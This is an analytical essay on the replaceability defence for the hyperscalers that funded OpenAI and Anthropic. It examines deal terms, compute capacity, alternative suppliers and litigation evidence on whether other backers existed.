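# Would someone else have funded OpenAI and Anthropic? Replaceability and the blame of Microsoft, Google and Amazon

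## The partnerships and the claim that someone else would have paid

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are leading developers of general-purpose artificial intelligence. Building their models costs billions of dollars a year, and much of the money and computing power has come from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which are far larger companies. Microsoft began supplying OpenAI with computing power in 2016 and became its dominant investor in 2019. Google and Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023.

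Some critics argue that this funding did harm by speeding up a dangerous technology or by pushing the laboratories to sell products early. A common reply is that if Microsoft had declined, Google, Amazon or a group of investors would have provided the money instead. This is the replaceability defence, the claim that a funder is not to blame, or is less to blame, because someone else would have funded the same thing. It combines several claims about business history with a moral claim, and each could be true while the others are false.

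### What a hyperscaler supplies

A hyperscaler is a company that owns and rents out computing power on the largest scale. Microsoft does so through Azure, Amazon through Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google through Google Cloud. Smaller firms also rent out computing power, including neoclouds, which are newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips.

An AI laboratory needs such a supplier both to train a model, which takes thousands of specialised chips running in parallel, and to answer users' requests once the model is finished, which takes more chips. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report on the three partnerships that used confidential documents from all five companies, describes the other requirements: buildings to house the chips, fast networks to connect them, cooling and a great deal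 of electricity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also each design their own chips. At the time of the study, a laboratory could not buy these chips and could only rent them from the company that designed them.

The cost of developing AI has grown quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The company tells investors that access to computing power is becoming the key constraint on AI development, according to EdexLive's *Anthropic plans $518 billion AI infrastructure spend as non-cancellable cloud commitments mount*, which cites Reuters.

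The useful measure is therefore frontier-scale compute, meaning the computing power needed at a given date to train and run models as strong as the best of that time. The date matters because a supplier that could have met OpenAI's needs in 2019 might have fallen far short of them in 2023.

### How a partnership works

The hyperscaler first invests in return for shares or convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. It often pays in instalments. Amazon, for instance, has agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, $5 billion at a time, as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

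In return, the lab promises to spend heavily on the investor's cloud. In the deals that FTC staff examined, the lab had to spend a large part of the investment this way, which the staff call circular spending. Anthropic has currently promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and must pay any shortfall. Such terms help produce lock-in, the contractual or technical dependence that makes it costly to change suppliers later.

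An investor can also pay partly in kind by providing computing at a discount. OpenAI had such an arrangement with Amazon before it partnered with Microsoft. By 2016 Amazon was giving it $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

The hyperscaler can also earn from the laboratory's sales by taking a share of revenue, licensing the models for its own products, or reselling them to its cloud customers for a fee. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

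The investors' influence varies considerably between deals. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, Microsoft's 2019 agreement made Azure the only cloud on which OpenAI could operate. Microsoft had no board seat, but because it had put in 85% of the partners' capital, it could block major decisions such as a merger or a change of structure. Amazon holds non-voting shares in Anthropic and has neither a board seat nor a board observer.

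These features affect who could count as a substitute funder, the firm or investor that would have stepped in had the actual funder declined. To replace a whole partnership, a substitute needed to supply both money and computing power, or find a second firm to supply the computing power. A pension fund, for example, can buy shares but has no data centres. A cloud company can supply both, and it gets part of its outlay back as revenue.

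### The main deals

The table below runs to 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Its early entries come from GeekWire and the FTC. Most of the recent ones come originally from Microsoft's quarterly report of 28 October, which Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) covers, and from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public.

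Published figures for Amazon's investment in Anthropic differ. A Reuters tally, relayed in Ámbito's *Desde Amazon hasta Google*, gives at least $13 billion invested and up to $20 billion to follow. Hindustan Times gives about $18 billion invested and up to $15 billion to follow, and Amazon's quarterly report also lists $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Both versions add up to $33 billion, so Amazon probably paid another $5 billion between the two counts.

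Amazon's share of Anthropic depends on the method of counting. Bloomberg puts it at roughly 9% if every convertible claim becomes shares, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the prospectus's projection for after the share sale. Infobae reports that Microsoft's exclusivity with OpenAI began to loosen in October 2025 and that an April 2026 agreement lets OpenAI work with other cloud providers. In late July, Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026) reported that Microsoft was giving up exclusive access to OpenAI's models, which may refer to the April agreement or a later change. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) gives the conditions of Google's latest investment, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation,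 but has pared gains since* (2026) covers the share sale.

| Date | Partners | Main terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft, OpenAI | $1 billion, with an option for a second billion; exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence | GeekWire |
| March 2021 | Microsoft, OpenAI | Up to $2 billion, which the companies kept private until January 2023 | GeekWire |
| January 2023 | Microsoft, OpenAI | $10 billion | GeekWire |
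| October 2024 | Microsoft, OpenAI | A reported $750 million, for a total of $13.75 billion | FTC |
| October 2025 | Microsoft, OpenAI | Restructuring: Microsoft gives up its control and holds about 27%; OpenAI promises a further $250 billion of spending on Azure | Infobae |
| April 2026 | Microsoft, OpenAI | Amendment: OpenAI keeps sharing revenue until 2030, up to a cap, and may use other clouds | Infobae |
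| September 2026 | Microsoft, OpenAI | Position at quarter's end: a 24% stake, and $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in three months | Infobae |
| 2023 | Google, Anthropic | $550 million, then a promise in October of up to $2 billion more | FTC |
| April 2026 | Google, Anthropic | Up to $40 billion: $10 billion first, and $30 billion that Google can make conditional on revenue targets | Ámbito; Rijo |
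| October 2026 | Google, Anthropic | Prospectus: Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 | Hindustan Times |
| November 2026 | Google, Anthropic | Google's parent, Alphabet, joins a $26 billion private share purchase; projected stake 13.7% | The Tech Portal; EconoTimes |
| 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic | Up to $4 billion | Hindustan Times |
| November 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic | A further $4 billion, for a total of $8 billion | FTC |
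| April 2026 | Amazon, Anthropic | Up to $20 billion on top of at least $13 billion; Anthropic promises over $100 billion of cloud spending in a decade | Ámbito |
| October 2026 | Amazon, Anthropic | Prospectus: about $18 billion invested, up to $15 billion to follow | Hindustan Times |
| November 2026 | Amazon, Anthropic | Projected stake after the share sale: 14.7% | EconoTimes |

The companies have also begun to fund each other's partners. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* relays a July 2026 Financial Times report that Amazon completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5%. Microsoft bought into Anthropic's private share purchase in November. So companies that the defence would name as substitutes have since funded the same laboratories. This is good evidence that other funders were available in 2026, but much weaker evidence that they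 were in 2019, when OpenAI had no ChatGPT and little revenue to show an investor.

### The defence in four premises

Spelled out, the replaceability defence runs as follows.

1. **Another funder was able.** At the time of the deal, some other firm or group of investors had the money and could supply or obtain the computing power.
2. **Another funder was willing.** It would in fact have stepped in, on terms that the laboratory would have accepted.
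3. **The result would have been much the same.** Any harm would have been about as bad and would have come about as soon.
4. **So the actual funder bears no blame, or less.**

The first three premises concern counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the funder declined. Let *H* be the harm that followed the actual funding, *H′* the harm that would have followed a substitute's funding, *H₀* the harm if nobody had stepped in, and *p* the probability of a substitute. The expected counterfactual impact is then

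*H* − [*pH′* + (1 − *p*)*H₀*].

If premises 1 and 2 are both true, *p* is close to 1, and if premise 3 is also true, *H′* is close to *H*, so the expression is close to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that *H* is 100 and *H₀* is 0. With a 90% chance of an equally harmful substitute, the funder's expected impact is 10. If the substitute would have done only 80 units of harm, the impact rises to 28. The funder can therefore make a sizeable difference even when a substitute is fairly likely, and delaying harm is part of that difference if later harm is less bad.

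The fourth premise is about blame, which the formula does not mention. Someone could accept that Microsoft's decision changed nothing and still hold Microsoft responsible for what it helped to build. On the stronger reading of the premise, replaceability might be a justification, which shows that the act was not wrong, or an excuse, which shows that the agent is not to blame for a wrong act. On the weaker reading, it is only a mitigation, which reduces the blame.

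The argument also has to be made separately for each deal, because finding a substitute for $1 billion in 2019 was a different problem from finding one for $10 billion in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. In 2017 Microsoft turned down an OpenAI request for a very large block of computing, and Google took the contract. Google did replace Microsoft in that case, but for a single project rather than a partnership.

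### Who has made the argument

People have used similar arguments more often to defend developing AI than to defend funding it. In May 2015, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The email later came out in Musk's litigation. Anthropic similarly argues, in the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026, that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier.

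In these statements, Altman and Anthropic both assume that somebody will build the technology, but neither accepts premise 3. Each defends a laboratory on the ground that it would do better than whoever took its place. That conflicts with the replaceability defence, which depends on there being no difference to make.

Microsoft's executives worried about losing OpenAI or its staff to competitors. In 2018 Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff". When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, feared that the staff would leave for a competitor. These were commercial reasons to stay close to OpenAI, and nobody quoted in GeekWire's account offers them as an answer to moral criticism. It would be unfair to attribute the four premises to Microsoft, Google or Amazon on this evidence. The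 premises are a reconstruction of an argument that outsiders make and that is familiar from debates over arms sales.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse with it

**Inevitability** is the claim that advanced AI would have arrived whatever anyone did. Replaceability is a narrower claim about one funder in one deal. Advanced AI might have been inevitable even if nobody else would have backed OpenAI in 2019, in which case Microsoft's money would still have affected who built it and when. Microsoft might also have been replaceable without AI being inevitable, if a dozen other firms were eager to fund OpenAI but governments could have stopped them all.

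Contributors sometimes say that their share was too small to matter, but Microsoft can hardly say so of 2019, when it supplied 85% of the capital. The replaceability defence doesn't depend on the size of the contribution. An enormous investment is replaceable if someone else was ready to make it, while a small one may be irreplaceable if nobody else was interested at the time.

The **compulsion** claim is that competition left the firm no acceptable choice. The evidence for Microsoft is an email of June 2019 in which Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Nadella called the email a good explanation of why he wanted the investment. But Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead, so the company had at least one other way to respond. The laboratories reason similarly about each other. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,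 Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research, and that it refuses to slow down alone. Competitive pressure affects a firm's own options, but it does not show whether another funder was ready to invest.

### Harm, benefit and the condition on blame

Critics make two main complaints. The first is that the money fueled a race in which each company spent more because it feared its rivals' progress, and Scott's email is consistent with this. The second is that investors pushed the laboratories to sell. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that Altman told her that meeting a $100 million revenue target in 2022 was important for keeping Microsoft's investment. In January 2023 Nadella urged Altman to start charging for ChatGPT sooner rather than later. The documents come from a partial record that Musk's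 side selected, and they show pressure to earn money from ChatGPT more clearly than pressure to launch it.

Defenders point out that the partnerships gave two young labs cheaper computing and a route to customers. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. Nadella and Altman presented the 2019 deal as a way to spread the benefits of AI widely while keeping safety central. Some would add that competition from OpenAI and Anthropic kept Google from dominating AI.

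The replaceability defence can be assessed without weighing these effects. The question is whether, if funding frontier AI was harmful, a funder is less to blame because another was ready to pay. Anyone who thinks the funding did no harm will see no blame to reduce. If the defence worked, it would also leave the funders little credit for the benefits, since any rival would have taken their place.

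## Which firms could supply the computing power

The replaceability defence starts from the claim that another firm could have done what Microsoft, Google or Amazon did. That firm would have needed enough chips and the electricity to run them, or a way to get both in time. It would also have needed capital, because the laboratories could not yet pay for their computing out of sales, and the ability to run the large clusters of chips on which laboratories train their models. A company can have any one of these without the others. The computing that a laboratory needs has also grown enormously since 2019, so the list of capable firms differs from one deal to the next.

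### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from TPUs, the chips Google designs itself. Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the world total.

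An H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up the computing power of different chips. Epoch AI divides the number of simple 8-bit calculations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit ignores differences in memory and software, which means that a million H100-equivalents of Google's chips are not directly interchangeable with a million of Nvidia's.

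Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by dividing the chip makers' sales among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It credits rented computing to the cloud company that rents it out, even where outside investors own part of the data centre. It counts a chip once the maker books the sale, which can be months before the chip is running. The split between buyers is much less certain before 2024, and the record begins in 2022, so it cannot show which firms could have supplied the computing power in 2019.

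OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The table below, with data from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), shows how much each used at the end of 2025, alongside figures for three developers that belong to larger companies.

| Developer | Computing in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
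| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure has the firmest basis because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million average American homes. To convert power to chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, allows up to half a year for new chips to start work, and divides the power by what each type of chip draws. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and got 1.64 million, which is close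 to the power-based figure. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when power gives 384,000 and spending gives 506,000.

The evidence about Anthropic's capacity is weaker. It comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, perhaps because much of its capacity arrived late in the year or because the Amazon and Google chips it uses are cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that a single Indiana campus, which Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year, so a total of around a million H100-equivalents is plausible.

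Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Even with Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI included, the total was probably under half. Other customers used the rest for advertising systems, image and video models, smaller developers' products and much else, so a substitute funder would have had to move some of that capacity to a new customer or buy more.

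### 2019: two clear substitutes

There is no good public figure for the chips and power that OpenAI needed in 2019, so the best guide is the supercomputer that Microsoft later built for OpenAI's exclusive use. Microsoft announced it in May 2020, ten months after their first deal. The FTC staff report cites Microsoft's claims that it ranked among the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers and was the largest yet in the public cloud. The money involved was the $1 billion from the 2019 deal.

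Microsoft built this machine for OpenAI, so a substitute only needed to be able to build one in about a year. Google and Amazon very probably could have. Google was already designing its own AI chips, had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $500 million or more, and had won OpenAI's large computing contract in 2017. Amazon had bought Annapurna Labs, a chip designer, in 2015 and had supplied OpenAI with computing before Microsoft did. Both companies could also have easily afforded $1 billion.

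There is little evidence about firms other than these two. Oracle also sells cloud computing, but Epoch AI is unsure how much computing power it had even in 2024. An investor with only money would still have needed a cloud company as a partner. Two firms besides Microsoft could therefore have supplied the computing power in 2019. This conclusion is based on what the two had built and bought, since neither had yet assembled a machine of this size for an outside laboratory.

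### Early 2023: the same firms, in a shortage

OpenAI's computing needs in January 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion, can be estimated roughly from later figures. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year and that this quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it had also quadrupled during 2023, OpenAI would have started the year with about 25,000 H100-equivalents, drawing less than 0.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI's remark that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023, implies a similar range. Renting an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023, so this computing power would have cost around $650 million a year at the start of 2023 and $2.7 billion a year by the end. OpenAI may well have paid less, because the FTC staff found that some partners received discounts much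 larger than certain advertised ones.

Epoch AI's growth rates also allow a rough estimate of the world's stock. If 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, the stock had tripled that year, and the amount added was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024, then the world had between 1.5 and 2 million at the end of 2023. The five largest owners held 63% of the total soon afterwards, an average of a little over 200,000 each. OpenAI's needs by the end of 2023 would have taken up about half of their average fleet. This would have been a heavy but possible load for Google or Amazon, and Microsoft did carry it. Meta had the chips but no cloud business, and Oracle's position was uncertain.

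The chip shortage is the strongest objection to counting Google and Amazon as able to supply the computing power in 2023. Developers reported waiting months to rent AI chips from the large clouds. One told reporters that access was impossible without an existing contract or payment in advance. A cloud company in the FTC study wrote in 2023 that it was turning away a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short bursts and could not commit to long-term deals.

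However, OpenAI was a different kind of customer, because a laboratory that promised to spend billions over several years was much more likely to get priority. In another internal document that the FTC staff quote, a cloud company complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. Google and Amazon both made large commitments to Anthropic later in 2023, so each could evidently find capacity for a frontier laboratory in a year of shortage. It is less clear whether either could have found it quickly enough for OpenAI, which was then serving the first rush of ChatGPT users. Two firms were therefore again able to supply the computing power, though there is more doubt about timing than in 2019.

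### Late 2026: more suppliers, but none large enough alone

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each needed more computing power than most single companies could spare. Epoch AI cites third-party forecasts that each will have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. At the end of 2025, OpenAI already had about a third as much computing power as Google owned and three-quarters as much as Meta owned.

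Both laboratories have responded by using several suppliers at once. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave and has signed with Google and Amazon. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google and has added Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceX. Of these six suppliers, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and CoreWeave have contracts with both laboratories. A laboratory that lost one supplier in late 2026 would therefore have to replace only part of its computing power.

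But the six have little capacity to spare. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026, and suggests that the two laboratories were the most likely cause. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic describes customer demand in its prospectus as consistently exceeding its available computing, and that the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months before using it. A firm that could replace a supplier with a year's notice may therefore be unable to do so in a month.

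*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that other estimates of its commitments range from at least $518 billion to $807 billion because they count different things. The higher figure includes spending that may never happen. Obligations this large would be hard for any single company to take over. According to Epoch AI, investment in data centres already uses up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction.

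### Who else could have stepped in

The companies outside the three differ in which parts of a partnership they could provide.

**Oracle** is one of the five largest owners of AI chips and uses most of them for its cloud business. It now supplies OpenAI, and xAI rented from it until at least 2024. Oracle could clearly provide frontier-scale compute by the middle of the decade, but it is harder to establish that it could have done so at the time of the early deals.

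**CoreWeave** is the largest of the neoclouds, with 850 megawatts of active data centres. At the end of 2025 it probably owned more chips than xAI, but its capacity was less than half of what OpenAI was using. It can also install chips quickly. It told investors in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it was doing this within weeks. Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are smaller competitors, and there are dozens more. A neocloud could plausibly host part of a laboratory's work, but another investor would probably have to provide the billions in capital.

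**SpaceX** shows that a company can become able to supply computing power within a few years. Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year of Microsoft's $10 billion deal, and xAI built the Colossus data centres in Memphis mainly to train and run its own models. It merged with SpaceX in early 2026, and the merged company then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The agreement gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* reports that Musk had called Anthropic "evil" earlier that year. So even a hostile competitor became a supplier once it had more chips than the revenue from its own products could cover.

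SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic are now worth up to $120.5 billion and run into 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. SpaceX reported 1.7 gigawatts of capacity at the end of September 2026. Musk has said Anthropic may want another 10 gigawatts, but Anthropic has announced no such agreement. SpaceX is also struggling to find enough power, cooling and electrical equipment for its expansion. None of this capacity existed in 2019 or early 2023, so the SpaceX example applies only to recent deals.

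**Meta** owned about 10% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. It has the money, the chips and the engineers. But it does not sell cloud services, it uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people, and it has its own AI laboratory. Since late 2025 it has even rented computing power from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. It would have been easier for Meta to build a rival to OpenAI than to become its supplier.

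**Nvidia** could offer money and priority access to chips. It had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a secondary account. But its cloud customers supply most of the buildings, power and networks. Nvidia's annual report states that one AI company generated a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from those customers. Epoch AI thinks this was very likely OpenAI.

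Investment funds can supply money without supplying computing power. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and the investment firm Coatue led a $30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, would also contribute mainly capital to a laboratory. Governments sometimes support computing directly, and such projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of the chips.

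Some of these firms together could replace a hyperscaler even if none could alone. GIC's money and CoreWeave's chips, for example, might provide much of what Amazon provides to Anthropic. Such a deal is harder to arrange because every party has to agree at about the same time. This option was also less available in the early years, when the neoclouds were smaller.

### Why a partner is harder to replace after a deal

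All these counts apply to a laboratory that is still free to choose a supplier, and its choice narrows once it signs with one. The FTC staff describe several causes, but they anonymised their published findings and did not measure how large the effects were.

One cause is circular spending. In September 2023 Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, equal to the most Amazon had then agreed to invest. A company in the study put the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership, although one cloud company maintained in public that separate teams handled investments and cloud contracts. According to another internal document, the cloud company could resell the computing power or use it itself if the laboratory ran out of money. An investment fund has no such protection, which makes a cloud company a more likely substitute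 than a fund with the same amount of money.

Another cause is exclusivity, which Microsoft and OpenAI reaffirmed in 2023. At least one partnership also effectively required the laboratory to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as up to date as those it sold directly. A laboratory that accepts such terms has less to offer other cloud companies.

Changing supplier is also slow and expensive for technical reasons. Software for AI chips often works with only one maker's products. Nvidia's CUDA platform runs only on Nvidia chips, and Amazon's Neuron runs only on Amazon's, so engineers have to rewrite code when they switch to another maker's chips. Moving large amounts of data can also incur fees. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving in December 2020, 17 months later.

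The contracts of 2026 involve much larger sums. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, Anthropic cannot cancel its promise to spend $110 billion with Amazon unless Amazon commits a material breach. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has also committed $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Reuters found that about 80% of the $518 billion estimate was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. After early 2027, either side can leave the SpaceX contracts with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could drop SpaceX far more cheaply than it could drop Amazon.

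Still, lock-in has not stopped the laboratories from adding suppliers. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it has already done much of the technical work needed to use more than one company. OpenAI has gained the right to use other clouds. Lock-in makes replacement slower, more expensive and dependent on the existing partner's consent, but not impossible.

If Microsoft had refused to invest the $10 billion in January 2023 but had kept its exclusive rights, another investor could have supplied the money, but OpenAI would still have had to spend it on Azure. Google or Amazon could have replaced Microsoft as both funder and supplier only if Microsoft had released OpenAI from the contract or OpenAI had found another way out. Microsoft would have been easier to replace in the 2019 deal because no such contract existed yet.

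### Few firms, but eager ones

The replaceability defence seems weaker because few firms could supply the computing power. At least one company in the FTC study believed that only a few firms could improve on the best models of the time. If only two other firms could have replaced Microsoft in 2019, two refusals would have left OpenAI without a partner of that kind.

But the chance of finding a substitute also depends on how much each firm wants the deal. Let *n* be the number of able firms and *q* the chance that each would step in. If their decisions are independent, the probability *p* that at least one does so is

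*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If ten able firms each have a 10% chance of stepping in, *p* is about 65%. If only two firms are able but each has a 90% chance, *p* is 99%, so a few firms that are likely to step in can support the defence better than many that are unlikely to. If those two firms each have only a 10% chance, *p* falls to 19%.

Scarcity can raise or lower *q*. A firm that is short of chips can host another laboratory only by taking chips from its own customers or models, which gives it a reason to refuse. Microsoft and Amazon both told investors in 2024 that they lacked enough AI capacity to meet demand. But when few laboratories lead the field and few companies can host them, each company may fear losing a laboratory to a rival. One cloud company in the FTC study saw its partnership partly as a way to keep a major laboratory from training only on a competitor's chips.

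The formula's assumption of independence is doubtful for the same reasons. Doubts about a young laboratory's prospects could have deterred both Google and Amazon, and a shortage of Nvidia chips would have affected many possible suppliers at once, though Google was better protected because it designed most of its own chips. Where a common cause could make all the substitutes refuse, the true value of *p* is lower than the formula gives. The number of able firms is therefore only a starting point for estimating *p*, which also depends on what those firms did, or were prepared to do, when each laboratory was looking for money.

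## Whether OpenAI had other backers

Google and Amazon could have built what OpenAI needed in 2019, but they may not have wanted to fund it. Offers and refusals of funding usually stay private, but a lawsuit has made public an unusual number of those involving OpenAI.

### Musk v. Altman as a source

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, arguing that they had turned a charity into a business, and accused Microsoft of helping them. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. The jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge agreed and also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, so nobody has ruled on the merits. Musk promised to appeal (International Business Times 2026,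 *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*).

The emails, memos and testimony are a partial record because the litigants chose what to show. The litigants were arguing about charity law, and neither side had to prove whether a rival had offered OpenAI money. If the exhibits contain no such offer, that is only weak evidence that nobody made one.

The witnesses' interests also affect how far their testimony can be trusted. Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI could have raised its money from donors. OpenAI replied that only a for-profit company could attract enough capital, and Microsoft presented itself as the firm that took a risk others avoided. Both defendants therefore gained from saying that other backers were scarce, but defending Microsoft as replaceable requires that someone else would have funded OpenAI.

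### 2016 and 2017: cloud companies compete for a customer

Amazon supported OpenAI before Microsoft did. AWS was among the donors that OpenAI listed when it announced its founding in December 2015, and Nadella asked his team the same day, "Did we get called to participate?" By August 2016 OpenAI was running its research on Amazon's discounted computing, under a contract due for renewal in September. Microsoft's staff saw a chance to win a well-known customer whose name would draw developers to Azure, according to GeekWire.

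Altman negotiated what he described to Musk as a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft over three years. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) gives the terms as $60 million of computing for $10 million. Amazon had been supplying $50 million of computing for the same price, so the two deals were similar. Altman complained that Amazon had become difficult about its terms, especially the marketing it wanted in return, and he thought its technology was weaker. Musk slightly preferred Microsoft, partly because he disliked Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. If Microsoft had not bid, OpenAI would probably have renewed with Amazon and accepted the marketing.

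Microsoft refused a far larger request in 2017. That June, Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest chips, so that OpenAI could train software to beat the best human players of Dota 2, a team video game. Altman later put the cost at about $300 million at Azure's list prices, and OpenAI could pay only part of that. Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* reports that Jason Zander, then head of Azure, told Nadella the deal would have to bring in at least $500 million of extra revenue. Nadella could not tell how OpenAI's research would help Microsoft, although he thought OpenAI was pushing AI harder than any of Microsoft's own teams or customers.

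Google took the contract instead, but it is unclear how much Google gave. GeekWire reports no price for the contract. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) cites estimates that the Dota 2 computing bill ran into the millions. If Google simply sold OpenAI a few million dollars' worth of computing, it replaced Microsoft as a supplier but did not replace it as a funder.

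### 2018: OpenAI runs short of money

In January 2018 Brett Tanzer, a Microsoft executive, told Altman that he was struggling to find anyone inside the company to sponsor a bigger deal. Altman had also proposed a partnership with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, in which OpenAI would share its technology in return for more support. Xbox was open to the idea but could not commit to the cost. Tanzer warned his superiors that OpenAI's people had recently been "across the lake" in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters.

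Scott's remark that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon" comes from this discussion. He also complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (interchangeable AI chips). Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would leave for Amazon, criticise Azure and then produce a major innovation that Microsoft's competitors would share.

These emails are good evidence that Microsoft's executives thought Amazon might back OpenAI. They are weaker evidence that Amazon would have, because the passages that GeekWire and Sherwood News quote include no offer from Amazon. Altman was also bargaining with Microsoft at the time and stood to gain if its executives believed another company might back OpenAI.

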